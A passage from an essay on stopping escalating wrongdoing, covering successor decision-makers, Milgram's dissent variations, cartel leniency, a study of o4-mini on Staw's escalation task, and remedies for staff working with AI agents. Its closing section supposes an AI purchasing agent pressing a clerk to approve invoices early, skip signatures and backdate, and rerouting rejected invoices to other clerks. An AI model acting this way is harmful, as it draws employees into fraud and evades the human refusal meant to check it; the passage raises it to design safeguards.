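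Dunegan's test found conditional support for separating the later decision from the first one. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested this advice directly in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, and FORRT lists their results as mixed. The first of their two experiments found no evidence that the benefit was stable over time. Whether the benefit lasts matters because a successor who approves one more payment is responsible for it when the next decision comes.

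Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argue in *Preference-based escalation* that a successor who already favors the project will persist with it just as much as the person who started it.

A successor who feels close to the first decision-maker may be no better at stopping. *Vicarious Entrapment* reports three small experiments with students. In one, 55 students took over a failing investment from another student. Those who had imagined his thoughts and feelings put more money into it than those who had tried to be objective (*d* = 0.58). In another, 33 economics students read nothing about their predecessor. Those who had first written about a time they worked with others invested more than those who had written about working alone. With so few people, the size of these effects is very uncertain, but they suggest that the freelancer should not ask a sympathetic friend who also works for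 the client.

### Other people who refuse

Participants in Milgram's obedience experiments were more likely to stop giving what they thought were painful shocks when they saw others refuse. In one variation, the participant worked with two actors posing as fellow participants, but only the real participant pressed the switches. One actor quit after the 150-volt shock, the point at which refusals were already most common, and the other quit after 210 volts. The experimenter then told the participant to carry on alone, but only 4 of 40 people went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 in the ordinary version.

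The difference is too large to be chance. The participants had already given ten or more shocks when the first actor quit, but whatever pressure to continue those shocks created, two refusals were usually enough to overcome it. Milgram thought that the actors gave participants the idea of refusing, made the shocks look improper and showed that nothing terrible happened to those who stopped. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show how effective a single dissenter would be, or one the participant couldn't see.

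Vinson had colleagues who shared her doubts, and all three accountants finally stopped together. Recruiters can prevent this by keeping people apart, as handlers in Ukraine do when they tell teenagers to keep quiet. The freelancer has never met anyone else who works for her client.

People can also object before anyone else does. In 1995, Andre Modigliani and François Rochat analyzed recordings from one version of Milgram's experiment and found that the earlier a participant began to resist, the more likely he was to refuse in the end. Objecting early may help because a person has less to justify so far, and because he may want to act consistently with an objection he has stated. But nobody assigned participants to object early, so those who did may have been the people most likely to refuse anyway.

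An objection can also fail, as Vinson's did when her bosses promised that the entry would not happen again. An objection probably works better if the person raising it has already decided what she will do if she gets only a promise.

### After the person is compromised

Once someone has done serious wrong, telling her that she should stop adds little, because she may well know it already. She needs a way to stop that has less severe consequences for her.

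The best evidence that an amnesty can stop an escalating course comes from price-fixing. In the United States, the first company to confess to a cartel can escape prosecution. Until 1993 this depended largely on prosecutors' discretion, and the Department of Justice received about one application a year. The department then made leniency automatic for a company that came forward before any investigation had begun, and extended the protection to employees who cooperated. Applications rose to more than one a month.

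That is a large increase in confessions to a real wrong, although there was no comparison group, and prosecutors were also seeking heavier penalties during the 1990s. The policy also gives full protection only to the first company to confess, so each member of the cartel has to worry that another will confess first. The freelancer's employer could not copy this advantage, because she knows of no accomplice who might report her first.

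Confidential reporting can also encourage people to come forward. Since 1976, NASA has run a system through which American pilots and others in aviation can report safety problems, including their own mistakes. It has received more than a million reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report promptly. This protection can cover a pilot who misheard an instruction, but it excludes crimes and deliberate violations, so similar protection would not help a freelancer who copied a restricted file on purpose.

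Many offers of leniency exclude the people who most need them. Ukraine's treason law exempts a citizen who reports his contact with a foreign power and the task it gave him, but only if he has done nothing to carry out the task. An amnesty should instead become more generous as people have more to lose by stopping.

In the ten-step example, expecting a complete amnesty would make people only slightly more willing to do wrong. A helper who could stop without penalty would gain 1 from the first step and nothing from the second, and would refuse the third. A recruiter who paid more could get him to take more steps, so an amnesty still has to require people to give up what they earned and say what they know.

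Blackmail needs a somewhat different remedy, because the threat works only while the secret matters. If the freelancer tells her employer about the file herself, the client has nothing left to reveal. She will do so only if she trusts the employer to treat her more kindly for confessing than for being found out, and only if her report does not go through someone the client can reach. Under American rules on security clearances, steps a person has taken to end her exposure to blackmail count in her favor. There seems to be no good measure of how many people come forward because of such rules.

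### A language model as adviser

An AI system could in principle act as the outsider with no earlier choice to defend. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested a language model on four versions of Staw's task, with 6,500 trials in total. They used the April 16, 2025 version of OpenAI's o4-mini, which is well behind current models.

When the model made both investments itself, it did not escalate. It gave its original division $4.7 million of the $20 million after bad results and $14.4 million after good ones. The model may have reproduced a known lesson, because its training data very probably included descriptions of Staw's experiment and the prompts kept much of that experiment's setting, including the years 1967 and 1972.

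In the second version, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment and now proposed a plan for the next one. The model endorsed the following shares of the plans, with 500 trials per case.

| The vice president's plan | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvest in the same division | 0% | 5.6% |
| Move the investment to the other division | 12.6% | 85.8% |

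The zero does not show that the model recognized escalation, because after bad results it also rejected almost nine in ten plans to leave the failing division. After good results, it usually supported moving money away from a division that was recovering. The prompts with bad results also mentioned that senior management was watching closely, which may have made the model more likely to reject any plan.

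The third version had two copies of the model discuss the decision for three rounds after bad results. They escalated in 46.2 percent of trials when one was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2 percent when they decided as equals. If this is right, a second opinion from a similar model could make matters worse. But the paper reports inconsistent figures. It gives the average share for one division as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, exactly the same as the escalation rates, but 0.487 for the two together. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73.

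In the last version, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades. His stock options depended on it, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues did not test the same case without the personal details, so the experiment does not show how much they mattered. The model may also have been writing what it expected such a character to do. Still, someone using a language model to check a decision has good reason not to give the model a role in the story or a stake in the outcome.

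### For the freelancer and for staff who work with AI agents

None of these remedies has been tested on someone in the freelancer's position. The closest evidence for each is as follows.

| Remedy | What the freelancer could do | What researchers or governments have tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| A limit set in advance | Give no client anything about a named colleague | Money |
| A planned pause | Wait a day before answering a request she would hide | Money and test strategies |
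| A new decision-maker | Let someone with no tie to the client decide | Money and an employee's pay |
| Others who refuse | Find people who have turned the client down | Apparent harm to a person |
| An early objection | Ask why the client wants the schedule | Apparent harm, without random assignment |
| Amnesty | Confess under a promise of leniency | Real price-fixing, without random assignment |
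| An AI adviser | Show it all the requests together | Imaginary money |

Most remedies for wrongdoing need other people, and the freelancer is alone with her client. An employee who takes requests from an AI agent at work should find such people more easily, but the agent has her employer's authority behind it, so refusing it may feel like refusing her boss.

Suppose an agent runs purchasing for a company and assigns tasks to a clerk. It asks her to approve an invoice before the goods arrive, then to approve one without a second signature, then to backdate a third. The company could set the limits in payment software that the agent can't change, so that they don't depend on the clerk's resolve. It could have a manager who did not set up the agent review the whole series of requests every month, because each request may look like a small exception on its own. It could also let staff see which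 kinds of request their colleagues have refused, which is the nearest equivalent to Milgram's two actors.

The clerk needs a way to report her earlier approvals without going through the agent, and a promise of leniency that covers more than honest mistakes. Her refusal should also stop a task. At WorldCom, Vinson's department made an entry that a finance head elsewhere had refused to make, and a purchasing agent could likewise send a rejected invoice to another clerk within seconds. To prevent this, the company would have to attach the refusal to the invoice and block further approval until a person had looked into the first clerk's reasons.
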